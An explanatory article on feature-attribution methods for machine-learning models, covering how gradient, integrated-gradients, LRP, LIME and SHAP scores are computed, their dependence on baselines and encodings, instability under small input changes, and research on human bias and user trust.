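# Feature-attribution explanations: human bias, instability under small input changes, and effects on user trust

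## What feature attributions are and what has been claimed against them

A feature attribution is an explanation of a single prediction by a machine-learning model. It gives each part of the input, called a feature, a score that represents how much that part contributed to the prediction. A feature can be a pixel in a photograph, a word in a review or a column in a table. For images, software usually draws the scores as a heatmap over the pixels, called a saliency map.

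People mostly want attributions for black-box models, whose inner workings the user cannot see or follow. A deep neural network is often a black box even to the engineers who trained it, because nobody can tell from millions of numerical weights why it gave a particular output. An attribution offers a short list of scores or one picture instead. In their survey of the methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe attribution as one of the main interfaces between complex models and their users.

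Since 2017, critics have raised three objections to feature-attribution explanations: the scores they assign to input features can change when the input barely changes, people read their own expectations into the scores, and the explanations do not raise trust in the model.

### A loan decision with three inputs

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with this formula, where income and debt are in thousands of dollars:

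score = 20 + (1 × income) − (2 × debt) + (3 × years in current job)

The bank lends to anyone who scores 50 or more. One applicant earns 40, owes 20 and has held the same job for 6 years. Their score is 20 + 40 − 40 + 18 = 38, so the bank declines. The average applicant earns 50, owes 10, has held the same job for 4 years and scores 62.

One way to explain the decision is to compare this applicant with the average one. Income is 10 below average, which lowers the score by 10 points. Debt is 10 above average, which lowers it by 20. Two extra years in the job add 6. The scores −10, −20 and +6 sum to −24, the gap between 62 and 38. Those three numbers are a feature attribution. The average applicant is its baseline, the input against which the method measures each contribution.

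A different baseline gives different scores. If the baseline is an imaginary applicant with zero in every column, income contributes +40, debt −40 and the job +18. Income now counts in the applicant's favor, although it counted against the same applicant under the previous baseline. Both scores are valid, since an income of 40 is above zero but below average.

Nobody needs an attribution for a formula this simple, because the weights can be read directly. The methods below are for models in which the effect of debt may depend on the applicant's income, job and existing debt.

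### The main methods

The oldest of the common methods uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to draw saliency maps for image classifiers. If $S_c(x)$ is the network's score for class $c$ on image $x$, the plain gradient is

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

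and their map shows its size at each pixel. They reasoned from the linear case. In a linear model, the size of a weight tells you how much the pixel matters, and very close to any one image a deep network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient. For the loan formula the gradient is simply the weights, 1, −2 and 3, so years in the job comes out on top. That ranking is partly an accident of units. If the bank recorded the job in months, the weight would be 0.25 and the job would come last.

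Gradient times input multiplies each feature's gradient by its value, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The method therefore has a built-in baseline of zero, and a pixel with the value zero always gets a score of zero. If black is coded as zero, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier recognized the ball.

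Both methods fail when a feature has already had its full effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although $x$ is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. A bank would meet the same problem if its score stopped rising above a certain income. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

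$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(z(t)\big)\,dt, \qquad z(t) = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x$$

Here $F$ is the model's output and $z(t)$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the line. In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half. The integral is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, as it should be. The scores always sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. The user has to pick the baseline, which for images is usually an all-black picture.

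Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the other end. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, take the network's output and divide it backward, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. A neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes a share to each neuron $i$ that feeds into it:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

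Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight on its connection to $k$, so each neuron receives relevance from $k$ in proportion to its contribution to $k$'s input. The total relevance stays the same from one layer to the next. Bach and colleagues define the method by that conservation requirement, which several different rules can meet. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that the basic rule gives the same result as gradient times input for networks built from piecewise linear units, provided the sums include the constant terms.

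SmoothGrad is a response to noisy maps. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, observed that the gradient at a pixel can swing sharply between two images that look identical to a person and that the network classifies in the same way. They proposed adding random noise to the image many times and averaging the resulting maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)\big)$$

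They found little visible improvement beyond about 50 noisy copies. The people building the methods therefore already knew about some of the instability that critics later criticized.

Grad-CAM works on regions and not on single pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s, whose layers hold grids of activations known as feature maps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take two steps. They average the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over all $Z$ positions in feature map $A^k$, which gives that map a weight. They then add up the weighted maps and discard negative values:

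$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks they used, which software then stretches to cover the photograph.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs nothing from inside the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make many altered copies of the input by switching features off, for instance by deleting words or graying out patches. They record the model's output for each copy, give more weight to copies close to the original, and fit a small linear model $g$ to the results:

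$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\ \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches the real model $f$ in the neighborhood $\pi_x$ of the input, and $\Omega$ penalizes complexity. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution.

SHAP borrows from game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the prediction as the payoff. Start from the average prediction, reveal the features one at a time, and note how far the expected prediction moves as each one arrives. A feature's score is its average movement over every possible order:

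$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the full set of features, and $f(S)$ is the expected output given only the features in $S$. With three loan inputs, there are six orders to average. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so for most models software has to estimate the scores by sampling. Lundberg and Lee proved that only this formula has all three of these properties: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. Sarpong and Commey point out that the proof does not define what it means for a feature to be missing, and different definitions give different scores.

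The table applies the methods to the declined applicant. The LIME row assumes that switching a feature off means setting it to zero and that the linear model keeps all three features. The SHAP row assumes that the features are independent of one another.

| Method | Scores for income, debt, years in job | Access the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1, −2, 3 | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | 1, −2, 3 | Gradients |
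| Gradient times input | 40, −40, 18 | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 40, −40, 18 | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients, average applicant as baseline | −10, −20, 6 | Gradients |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 40, −40, 18 | Weights and activations |
| Grad-CAM | Does not apply | Gradients and feature maps |
| LIME | 40, −40, 18 | Outputs only |
| SHAP | −10, −20, 6 | Outputs only, though faster versions use the model's internals |

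In practice, the methods differ in who can run them. An outside auditor who can submit applications and see the scores could use LIME or the basic form of SHAP. The gradient methods and relevance propagation require access to the model itself, though relevance propagation works even where the network's activations have no gradient.

The table shows three different answers for a fully transparent model. With more complicated models, the methods can disagree even when they share a baseline. For example, a lender might offer the smaller of two amounts, one based on salary and one on savings. If an applicant's amounts are 1 for salary and 3 for savings, and the baseline is zero, integrated gradients assigns all the credit to salary, while the Shapley calculation splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use the same function as an example, concede that preferring one result over the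 other seems somewhat subjective. This complicates any test of faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model used, because two faithful attributions can differ if they measure different things.

### What developers hoped for

The most concrete hope for feature attributions was that they would help people debug models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out test posts. LIME's list of weighted words made it obvious that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host," which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. The test score had hidden this fault. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier was 57.3% accurate on a new set of web pages about the two subjects.

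Researchers also hoped that attributions would help people who know the subject but not the model to oversee it. Bach and colleagues wanted human experts to be able to check a classification by looking at the heatmap. Sundararajan and colleagues imagined a doctor who sees which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, learns the model's strengths and weaknesses, and compensates for them. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), a study of uncertainty in LIME, adds fairness and privacy checks to these uses.

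Ribeiro and colleagues started from the practical concern that people will not use a model they do not trust. Some developers were careful about what kind of trust they wanted. Lundberg and Lee wrote of "appropriate user trust." Selvaraju and colleagues thought the goal of explanations should depend on how good the model is. If it is much weaker than people, explanations should expose its failures. If it is about as good, they should establish appropriate trust, and if it is much better, they should help people learn from it.

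### The charge of 2019

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) briefly set out their objections to scoring individual features. They did so to explain the need for their alternative, a method that finds recurring visual concepts, such as a wheel or a police logo, and scores how much each concept matters to a whole class of images.

Their first complaint was that attributions are unreliable. They cited two studies that bear on stability, the degree to which an attribution stays the same when the input changes slightly and the prediction does not. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) examines simple shifts of the input, such as adding a constant to every pixel. *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) examines small perturbations that an adversary designs.

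They called the evidence from human experiments a more important concern. They wrote that feature attributions are "susceptible to human confirmation biases," citing *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), in which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues showed people saliency maps for photographs of objects, such as cabs, with captions written on them. They also claimed that attributions do not increase people's understanding of a model or their trust in it, citing the same paper and *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018), which includes experiments on predicting apartment prices.

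There are reasons to read this as an advocate's summary. Three of the four studies share at least one author with the 2019 paper, and the fourth, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, comes from a separate group. The overlap does not make the charge wrong, but the charge covers feature-based explanations in general, while each study examined particular methods or models and particular tasks. Ghorbani and colleagues also acknowledged a weakness in the rival approach, noting that earlier concept-based methods depend on people to choose which concepts to test, and people may choose badly.

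Each of these criticisms can be right or wrong independently of the others. Researchers can test stability without human participants. A perfectly stable and faithful method could still mislead readers, and readers could understand an attribution correctly without trusting the model more.

### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. Saliency maps are easy to read this way. Suppose a map of a dog photo has a bright patch near the dog's face and bright specks across the grass. Someone who expects the network to recognize the dog by its face can easily take the patch as the explanation and the specks as noise, while someone who suspects that the network relies on the grass can use the same map to support that view.

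This is awkward for the methods because prior knowledge is also supposed to make them useful. Ribeiro and colleagues expected people to accept or reject a prediction by comparing the explanation with what they know about the subject, which is how a reader spots that "Host" is a poor sign of atheism. Relying on prior knowledge becomes a problem when the explanation could not have changed the reader's mind. If a loan officer would have concluded "it was the debt" from any plausible set of scores, the scores did not affect the conclusion. An experimenter can check for this by giving people attributions from models that rely on different features and seeing whether their conclusions differ.

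The bias can also enter earlier, when developers decide which methods are good. Smilkov and colleagues had no correct answers to compare their maps with, so they judged them partly by whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels in a plain gradient map might accurately show how the network decides. If so, a cleaner map is easier to believe but less faithful. Lundberg and Lee likewise counted agreement with human intuition in favor of their method. Such agreement is reasonable to want, but selecting for it will tend to favor explanations that match what people already expect.

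### Three meanings of trust

The complaint that attributions do not increase trust can mean several things. Stated trust is how much trust or confidence in a model people report in a questionnaire. Reliance is how far their decisions follow the model's output. Calibrated trust means following the model when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong.

Suppose a loan officer makes yes-or-no decisions on 100 applications with help from a model that is right about 80 of them. Without attributions, the officer rates the model 4 out of 7 for trust. The officer follows it in 72 of the 80 cases where it is right and 8 of the 20 where it is wrong, and so makes 84 correct decisions. The bank then adds attributions that look sensible, and the officer's rating rises to 6. The officer now follows the model in 76 of the cases where it is right and 18 of those where it is wrong. Stated trust and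 reliance have both increased, but correct decisions have fallen to 78, fewer than the 80 the officer would get by always following the model.

A second officer starts from the same position, but the attributions reveal some strange reasoning, and this officer's stated trust drops to 3. The officer still follows the model in 80 cases, but it is right in 76 of them and wrong in only 4, so 92 of the officer's decisions are correct. The bank should prefer this result to the first officer's, even though the first officer's questionnaire ratings would be higher.

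Trusting a model is also different from trusting one of its predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a network that labeled an acoustic guitar as an electric one. LIME highlighted the fretboard, which the two instruments share. They argued that this explanation enhances trust in the classifier, even though its answer was wrong, because the mistake was reasonable. That may be a fair judgment of the model, but it would be a poor reason to accept the label.

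More trust is good only if the model deserves it, and a useful explanation sometimes reduces trust. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students with training in machine learning, and 10 of the students said they trusted it to work in the real world. After the students saw LIME explanations for the same images, only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked at the images twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. Even so, the drop in trust was the right response to this classifier, and a researcher who asked only whether explanations raise trust would have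 recorded it as a failure.

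## Mathematical arguments that an attribution can change when the prediction does not

One clear example is enough to show that attribution scores can change when the prediction does not. Researchers have built such examples by re-encoding the input and adjusting the network to match, by making a tiny change to the input, and by retraining the model while keeping the input the same. Only the tiny change to the input tests stability directly. The other two methods change the model, which limits what their results can prove.

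### Shifting the input and the network together

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, proposed a requirement called input invariance. If a transformation of the input leaves the model's behavior unchanged, it should leave the attribution unchanged too. They tested this by adding the same vector $m$ to every input.

A neuron in the network's first layer computes $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ holds its weights and $b$ is a constant called the bias. If every input becomes $x + m$, an engineer can cancel the shift by changing the bias to $b - w \cdot m$:

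$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

Each first-layer neuron now produces the same number as before, and the later layers are unchanged, so the output is identical for every image. The gradient is also identical, because the weights and the activity of every neuron are the same.

Suppose a network has a single neuron and two input pixels, coded from 0 for black to 1 for white. The weights are (2, 1), the bias is 0 and the image is (1, 0), so the output is 2. Shifting both pixels by −1 makes white 0 and black −1. The image becomes (0, −1) and the bias becomes 0 − (−2 − 1) = 3. The output is 0 − 1 + 3 = 2, as before.

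The shift changes gradient times input from (2, 0) to (0, −1), even though the output stays the same. The white pixel, which had all the attribution, now has none, and the black pixel has a negative score. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros changes in the same way. If the baseline is instead an image filled with the darkest pixel value in the data, the baseline shifts with the images, from (0, 0) to (−1, −1), and the scores stay at (2, 0).

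| | Original encoding | Both pixels shifted by −1 | Only the first pixel shifted by −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Plain gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | (2, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, darkest-pixel baseline | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 1) |

In the last column, the shift differs from pixel to pixel, and the darkest-pixel baseline fails too. The darkest value in the data is now −1, so the baseline is (−1, −1). But black is still 0 for the second pixel, so although that pixel is black in the image, it differs from the baseline and gets a score of 1.

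Kindermans and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons on pixels coded from 0 to 1, then corrected its biases to make a second network for pixels coded from −1 to 0. Both networks classified 98.3% of the digits correctly because they compute the same function in two encodings.

Plain gradients gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input gave different ones. Integrated gradients failed this test with a baseline of zeros and passed with the darkest-pixel baseline. Layer-wise relevance propagation failed because it implicitly uses zero as its reference point. SmoothGrad had the same result as the method it averaged. When Kindermans and colleagues used a checkerboard as the shift, integrated gradients also failed with the darkest-pixel baseline, and the checkerboard appeared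 in the map.

They also worked backward from a picture they wanted to see. If $\hat{s}$ is the desired map and $g$ is the gradient at one chosen image $x$, the shift

$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{g} - x$$

A shift calculated by dividing pixel by pixel makes gradient times input equal $\hat{s}$ for that image. The experiment used a hand-drawn cat as $\hat{s}$ and limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. Gradient times input, relevance propagation and integrated gradients with either baseline all showed a cat as the explanation for a digit.

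PatternAttribution, a reference-point method that Kindermans had designed with several of the same coauthors, gave the same attributions under every shift they tried. It takes its reference point from how the pixels vary together across the data, which adding a constant does not affect. Kindermans and his coauthors claimed only that at least one transformation makes many methods go wrong. They noted that many of those methods would have passed if someone had first normalized the data to undo the shift.

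### Encodings and baselines

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, point out that the constant-shift test requires a change to the network's biases. This is a serious objection if the test is meant to measure stability. With its bias still at 0, the original neuron outputs −1 for the shifted image (0, −1), instead of 2. The shift is also large, covering the whole distance from white to black on MNIST. The result therefore only weakly supports the complaint that scores change when the input barely changes, although the critics of 2019 cited it when they called attributions unreliable.

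It does establish that some attribution scores depend on how the inputs are recorded. The loan formula has the same problem. If the bank starts recording each figure as the difference from the average applicant's, the constant in the formula has to rise from 20 to 62 to keep every applicant's score the same. The declined applicant still scores 38, but gradient times input now gives −10, −20 and 6 instead of 40, −40 and 18, because "zero" now means "average."

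Someone looking at a saliency map usually does not know whether the software stored black as 0 or as −1, and should not need to. But engineers routinely rescale images before training a network, and a default baseline of zeros then represents whatever color the rescaling mapped to zero, which could be black or medium gray. Two teams could therefore explain the same decision by the same network and publish different maps, and neither map would show why they differ.

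Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, argued that the constant-shift test compares the zero and darkest-pixel baselines unfairly, because only the darkest-pixel baseline moves with the data. When Tan shifted the zero baseline by the same amount as the images, integrated gradients produced the original map again.

The algebra supports this reply and extends it to any shift, patterned or not. If the input and the baseline both move by $m$, the difference between them is unchanged, and so are the gradients along the line that joins them. In the last column of the table, the baseline (0, 0) would become (−1, 0), and the scores would go back to (2, 0).

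Yet Tan reports that a cross-shaped shift still changed the map, even with a baseline shifted to match. That cannot happen if the new biases fully cancel the shift, so the cause is probably the networks and not integrated gradients. The biases may not have fully cancelled the shift because a convolutional network normally applies one bias per filter across the whole image, and a single number cannot cancel a shift that varies from place to place.

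The constant-shift result is therefore best understood as a case of the baseline problem, in which the scores depend on a baseline the user has to choose. The axioms behind integrated gradients do not help with that choice, because they apply to whatever baseline the user supplies (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022, *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*).

Every common baseline has some drawback. A black baseline cannot give any credit to black pixels. Some developers average the scores from a black and a white baseline, or from many training images used as baselines. Others use a blurred copy of the image. Another option is to give each baseline pixel the color farthest from the one in the image, so that no pixel gets zero credit by default. Tan objects that such a baseline is not free of information, because it still contains the outline of the object.

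Tan's own proposal is to use as the baseline the input for which the model's prediction is most uncertain, meaning that the entropy of its predicted probabilities, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, is as high as possible. Tan first tested this on artificial tabular data in which the relevant features were known in advance. Integrated gradients matched those features most closely when the baseline was near the point of highest entropy. The correct attributions for MNIST are not known, so Tan compared the results with a vote among several explanation methods instead. A baseline of zeros did well for networks whose predictions were most uncertain near zero. For two networks whose predictions were most uncertain elsewhere, the best baseline shifted from zero toward the point of highest entropy but did not reach it.

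The MNIST evidence comes from a vote among attribution methods, so it is only as reliable as those methods. A practical drawback is that each model gets its own baseline, so the scores of two models are no longer measured from the same point. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method," and recommend that anyone who publishes a heatmap also report the baseline behind it. This advice is sensible, but it helps only readers who know how the choice of baseline affects the scores.

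### Tiny changes to the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, left the network alone and altered the image by an amount too small to see. They call an interpretation fragile if two images look the same to a person and get the same label from the network but receive substantially different explanations. Their mathematical account starts from the gradient. If $S$ is the network's score for a class and $\delta$ is a small change to the input $x$, then

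$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

$H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives showing how quickly the slope for each feature changes as each feature changes. For a linear model such as the loan formula, every entry is zero, so the gradient never changes. An attack on a gradient explanation can therefore work only if the model is nonlinear.

The simplest curved model sends a weighted sum through one nonlinear function $g$, so that $S = g(w \cdot x)$. Ghorbani and colleagues calculated how much the score of each feature changes relative to its original size:

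$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i} = \frac{(w \cdot \delta)\, g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}$$

They then considered an adversary who moves every feature by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The term $w \cdot \delta$ then equals $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum can grow with the number of features even if the length of the weight vector is fixed. For a vector of length 1 with $d$ weights of equal size, the sum is $\sqrt{d}$. That is 10 for 100 features and about 388 for a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 input values. Changes too small to see in any single pixel can therefore add up to a large change in $w \cdot \delta$.

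However, every score in this model grows or shrinks by the same factor, because the right-hand side of the equation has no $i$ in it, so the explanation stays the same. The most important feature remains the most important, and a heatmap scaled to its own maximum looks the same. In their experiments, Ghorbani and colleagues divide the scores for each image by their total so that only relative changes count. By that measure, the one-unit model is not fragile. They also acknowledge another limitation of the model, which is that the change that moves the scores most also moves the prediction most.

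Both limitations disappear with more units. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient is a mixture of the units' weight vectors, and each unit's slope determines its share. A small change to the input can alter one unit's slope much more than the others, which changes the mixture and can change the ranking of features. Ghorbani and colleagues found that when the units' weight vectors are at right angles to one another, the direction that changes the gradient most is generally not the direction that changes the output most. An adversary can therefore look for a direction that changes the gradient while barely changing the output.

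A two-input example makes the flip visible. Suppose a lender offers the larger of two amounts, one based on salary and one on savings:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$$

At (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0). Changing each input by 0.01, to (0.99, 1.00), leaves the output at 1.00 but changes the gradient to (0, 1), so all the attribution moves from salary to savings. The table gives the scores from four methods, with a baseline of zeros where a method needs one. SmoothGrad uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

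| Method | Scores at (1.00, 0.99) | Scores at (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.528, 0.472 | 0.472, 0.528 |
| Shapley values | 0.505, 0.495 | 0.495, 0.505 |

Integrated gradients is no steadier than the plain gradient here, because salary is ahead along the entire line from zero to the first point and savings is ahead along the entire line to the second. Lundstrom and colleagues proved more generally that, for a common class of functions, the change in integrated gradients can exceed any fixed multiple of the change in the input, though they also identified functions for which a limit exists. The SmoothGrad and Shapley values barely change, but the two features still swap order. Under any of the four methods, a lender who reported only the "main reason" for the offer would therefore give different reasons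 at the two points.

This example is less artificial than it may look. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. Since $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, one such unit is enough to build it. A ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at sharp kinks. On each piece the Hessian is zero, so the Hessian formula predicts no change at all, and the gradient changes only where the input crosses a kink. Researchers who analyze these networks often replace the ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus:

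$$\text{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta x})$$

A large $\beta$ gives a sharp bend, close to the original kink, and a small $\beta$ gives a gentle one.

### The shape of constant output

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the same problem geometrically. The inputs that give a network exactly the same output form a surface, much as points of equal height form a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface and points in the direction of steepest ascent. A hiker who follows a contour around the sharp end of a ridge stays at the same height while the uphill direction changes quickly. Similarly, an input can move along the surface without changing the output while its gradient turns sharply.

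For the lender's formula, the contour for an output of 1.00 has a right-angled corner at (1, 1). The two applications lie on either side of the corner, about 0.014 apart in a straight line and 0.02 apart along the contour. The gradient turns by 90 degrees between them.

Dombrowski and colleagues proved a limit on how far the gradient can turn in a softplus network. If $n(p)$ is the gradient at point $p$, scaled to length 1, then for nearby points on the same surface

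$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \le \beta C\, d(p, p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature of the surface in the neighborhood, $d$ is the distance along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The proof also assumes that the gradient does not shrink to zero in that neighborhood. Two images that look almost identical can be far apart along a winding surface, so the bound can allow a large change in the attribution even when the image changes little.

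The inequality sets an upper bound on how much an explanation can change, so it guarantees stability where curvature is low but does not prove that a highly curved network will have unstable explanations. As $\beta$ grows and softplus approaches ReLU, the bound increases without limit and no longer guarantees stability. Besides proving the theorem, Dombrowski and colleagues altered photographs so that a picture of a dog received the saliency map of a cat.

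They propose computing the explanation from a copy of the network in which softplus units with a small $\beta$ replace the ReLUs, and they found that a value of about 1 works well. They proved that in a network with one layer this gives essentially the same result as SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies. It needs one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad usually needs 10 to 50. For deeper networks they observed only that the two kinds of map look similar. Applied to the lender's formula at (1.00, 0.99), a $\beta$ of 1 gives scores of 0.502 and 0.498. Those scores are stable, but they describe a smoothed formula that the lender does not use. Under the lender's actual formula, raising savings from 0.99 to 0.995 would not have raised the offer.

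Developers can avoid this mismatch by smoothing the model itself. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a follow-up, adds a penalty on the size of the Hessian during training and reports that explanations from networks with a strong penalty changed less under random perturbations. Weight decay, a common technique that keeps a network's weights small, also helped. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) notes that computing the full Hessian for the exact penalty is usually infeasible, and uses the exact version only on three tabular datasets.

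### Whether the method or the model is to blame

Ghorbani and colleagues defend the methods they attacked, arguing that the maps change because the network is fragile. A gradient map is supposed to measure how sensitive the network is at one particular input. The map for a perturbed input measures the sensitivity at that new input, so both maps can be correct even though they differ.

The lender's formula should get different attributions at (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00). At the first point, a little more salary would raise the offer but a little more savings would not, and at the second the reverse is true. A method that gave identical scores at both points would hide this difference. Stability and faithfulness can therefore conflict, so it makes little sense to demand perfectly stable explanations of a model that is not smooth.

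The defense is less reassuring to the person reading the map. Applicants who ask why they were offered 1.00 probably want a reason that would still hold if their savings were 1% higher. The gradient is correct, but it describes only the effect of infinitesimal changes to their current inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where a doctor might use the highlighted part of a scan to decide where to take a biopsy. If an adversary can move the highlight without changing the diagnosis, it does not matter much to the patient whether the method or the network made that possible.

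The defense does not apply to the constant shift either. The two MNIST networks compute the same function, so an irregular model cannot explain why their maps differ. If each map is correct relative to its baseline, the fault lies in the default baseline, whose meaning changes when the input encoding changes. An engineer can fix that without changing the network.

### Correlated features and retrained models

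Suppose a bank's data contains two nearly identical measures of income, $x_1$ and $x_2$. One training run produces the model $3x_1 + x_2$ and another produces $x_1 + 3x_2$. For an applicant with 10 in both columns, both models predict 40, but gradient-times-input attributions are (30, 10) for the first model and (10, 30) for the second. The two measures are too similar for the data to show which one matters more.

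Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this familiar problem into a theorem. It concerns features that are collinear, which means strongly correlated with one another, and it ranks them by their importance to the model as a whole. One such measure is the average size of a feature's SHAP score over many inputs. They define three properties that a ranking might have:

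- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher score.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training process could produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair and allows no ties.

The theorem's one assumption is that, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce a model that scores the first higher and another that scores the second higher. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property.

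The proof takes four lines. Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it must place one of two correlated features above the other, say income above savings. Because it is stable, that order is the same for every model. But by assumption, savings scores higher than income in some model, and a faithful ranking must put savings first for that model. This contradicts the fixed order, so no ranking can have all three properties. The argument has been verified in Lean, a proof-checking language.

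In this theorem, the input can stay the same while the developer retrains the model with a different random seed, so "stable" does not mean stable under small input changes. Caraker and colleagues make the same distinction, and they say their result is not a criticism of SHAP, which correctly computes the scores for each model.

Correlation is not part of the proof itself. They use it to argue that the assumption will usually hold. They suppose that swapping the two features would leave the statistics of the data unchanged, and that training has some randomness and no built-in bias toward either feature. Each order should then occur half the time. They acknowledge that one step, the claim that two scores almost never tie exactly, is informal.

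The swap condition is strict, because two closely correlated features can still differ in importance. In a set of Lending Club loans, a borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs in that data. In a set of breast tumor measurements, by contrast, two measures of tumor size with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Their subtitle, that no ranking is faithful, stable and complete "under collinearity," is too broad, because the features also have to be about equally useful.

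Some of the instability measured in the tumor study came from the experiment itself, because each seed also changed which cases were in the test set. When Caraker and colleagues fixed the test set, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

They also explain how a chance choice early in training can lead to a large difference in scores. Gradient boosting builds a model from a long series of decision trees, each correcting the remaining errors. If two features carry the same information, the one the first tree happens to use takes most of the shared signal. In an idealized calculation, the ratio between their scores is $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is their correlation, or about 5.3 for a correlation of 0.9. In simulations, the trees used one feature about 2 times as often as the other when each tree had a single split, and 1.3 times as often when the trees were three levels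 deep, so the researchers treat the formula as a guide to the order of magnitude.

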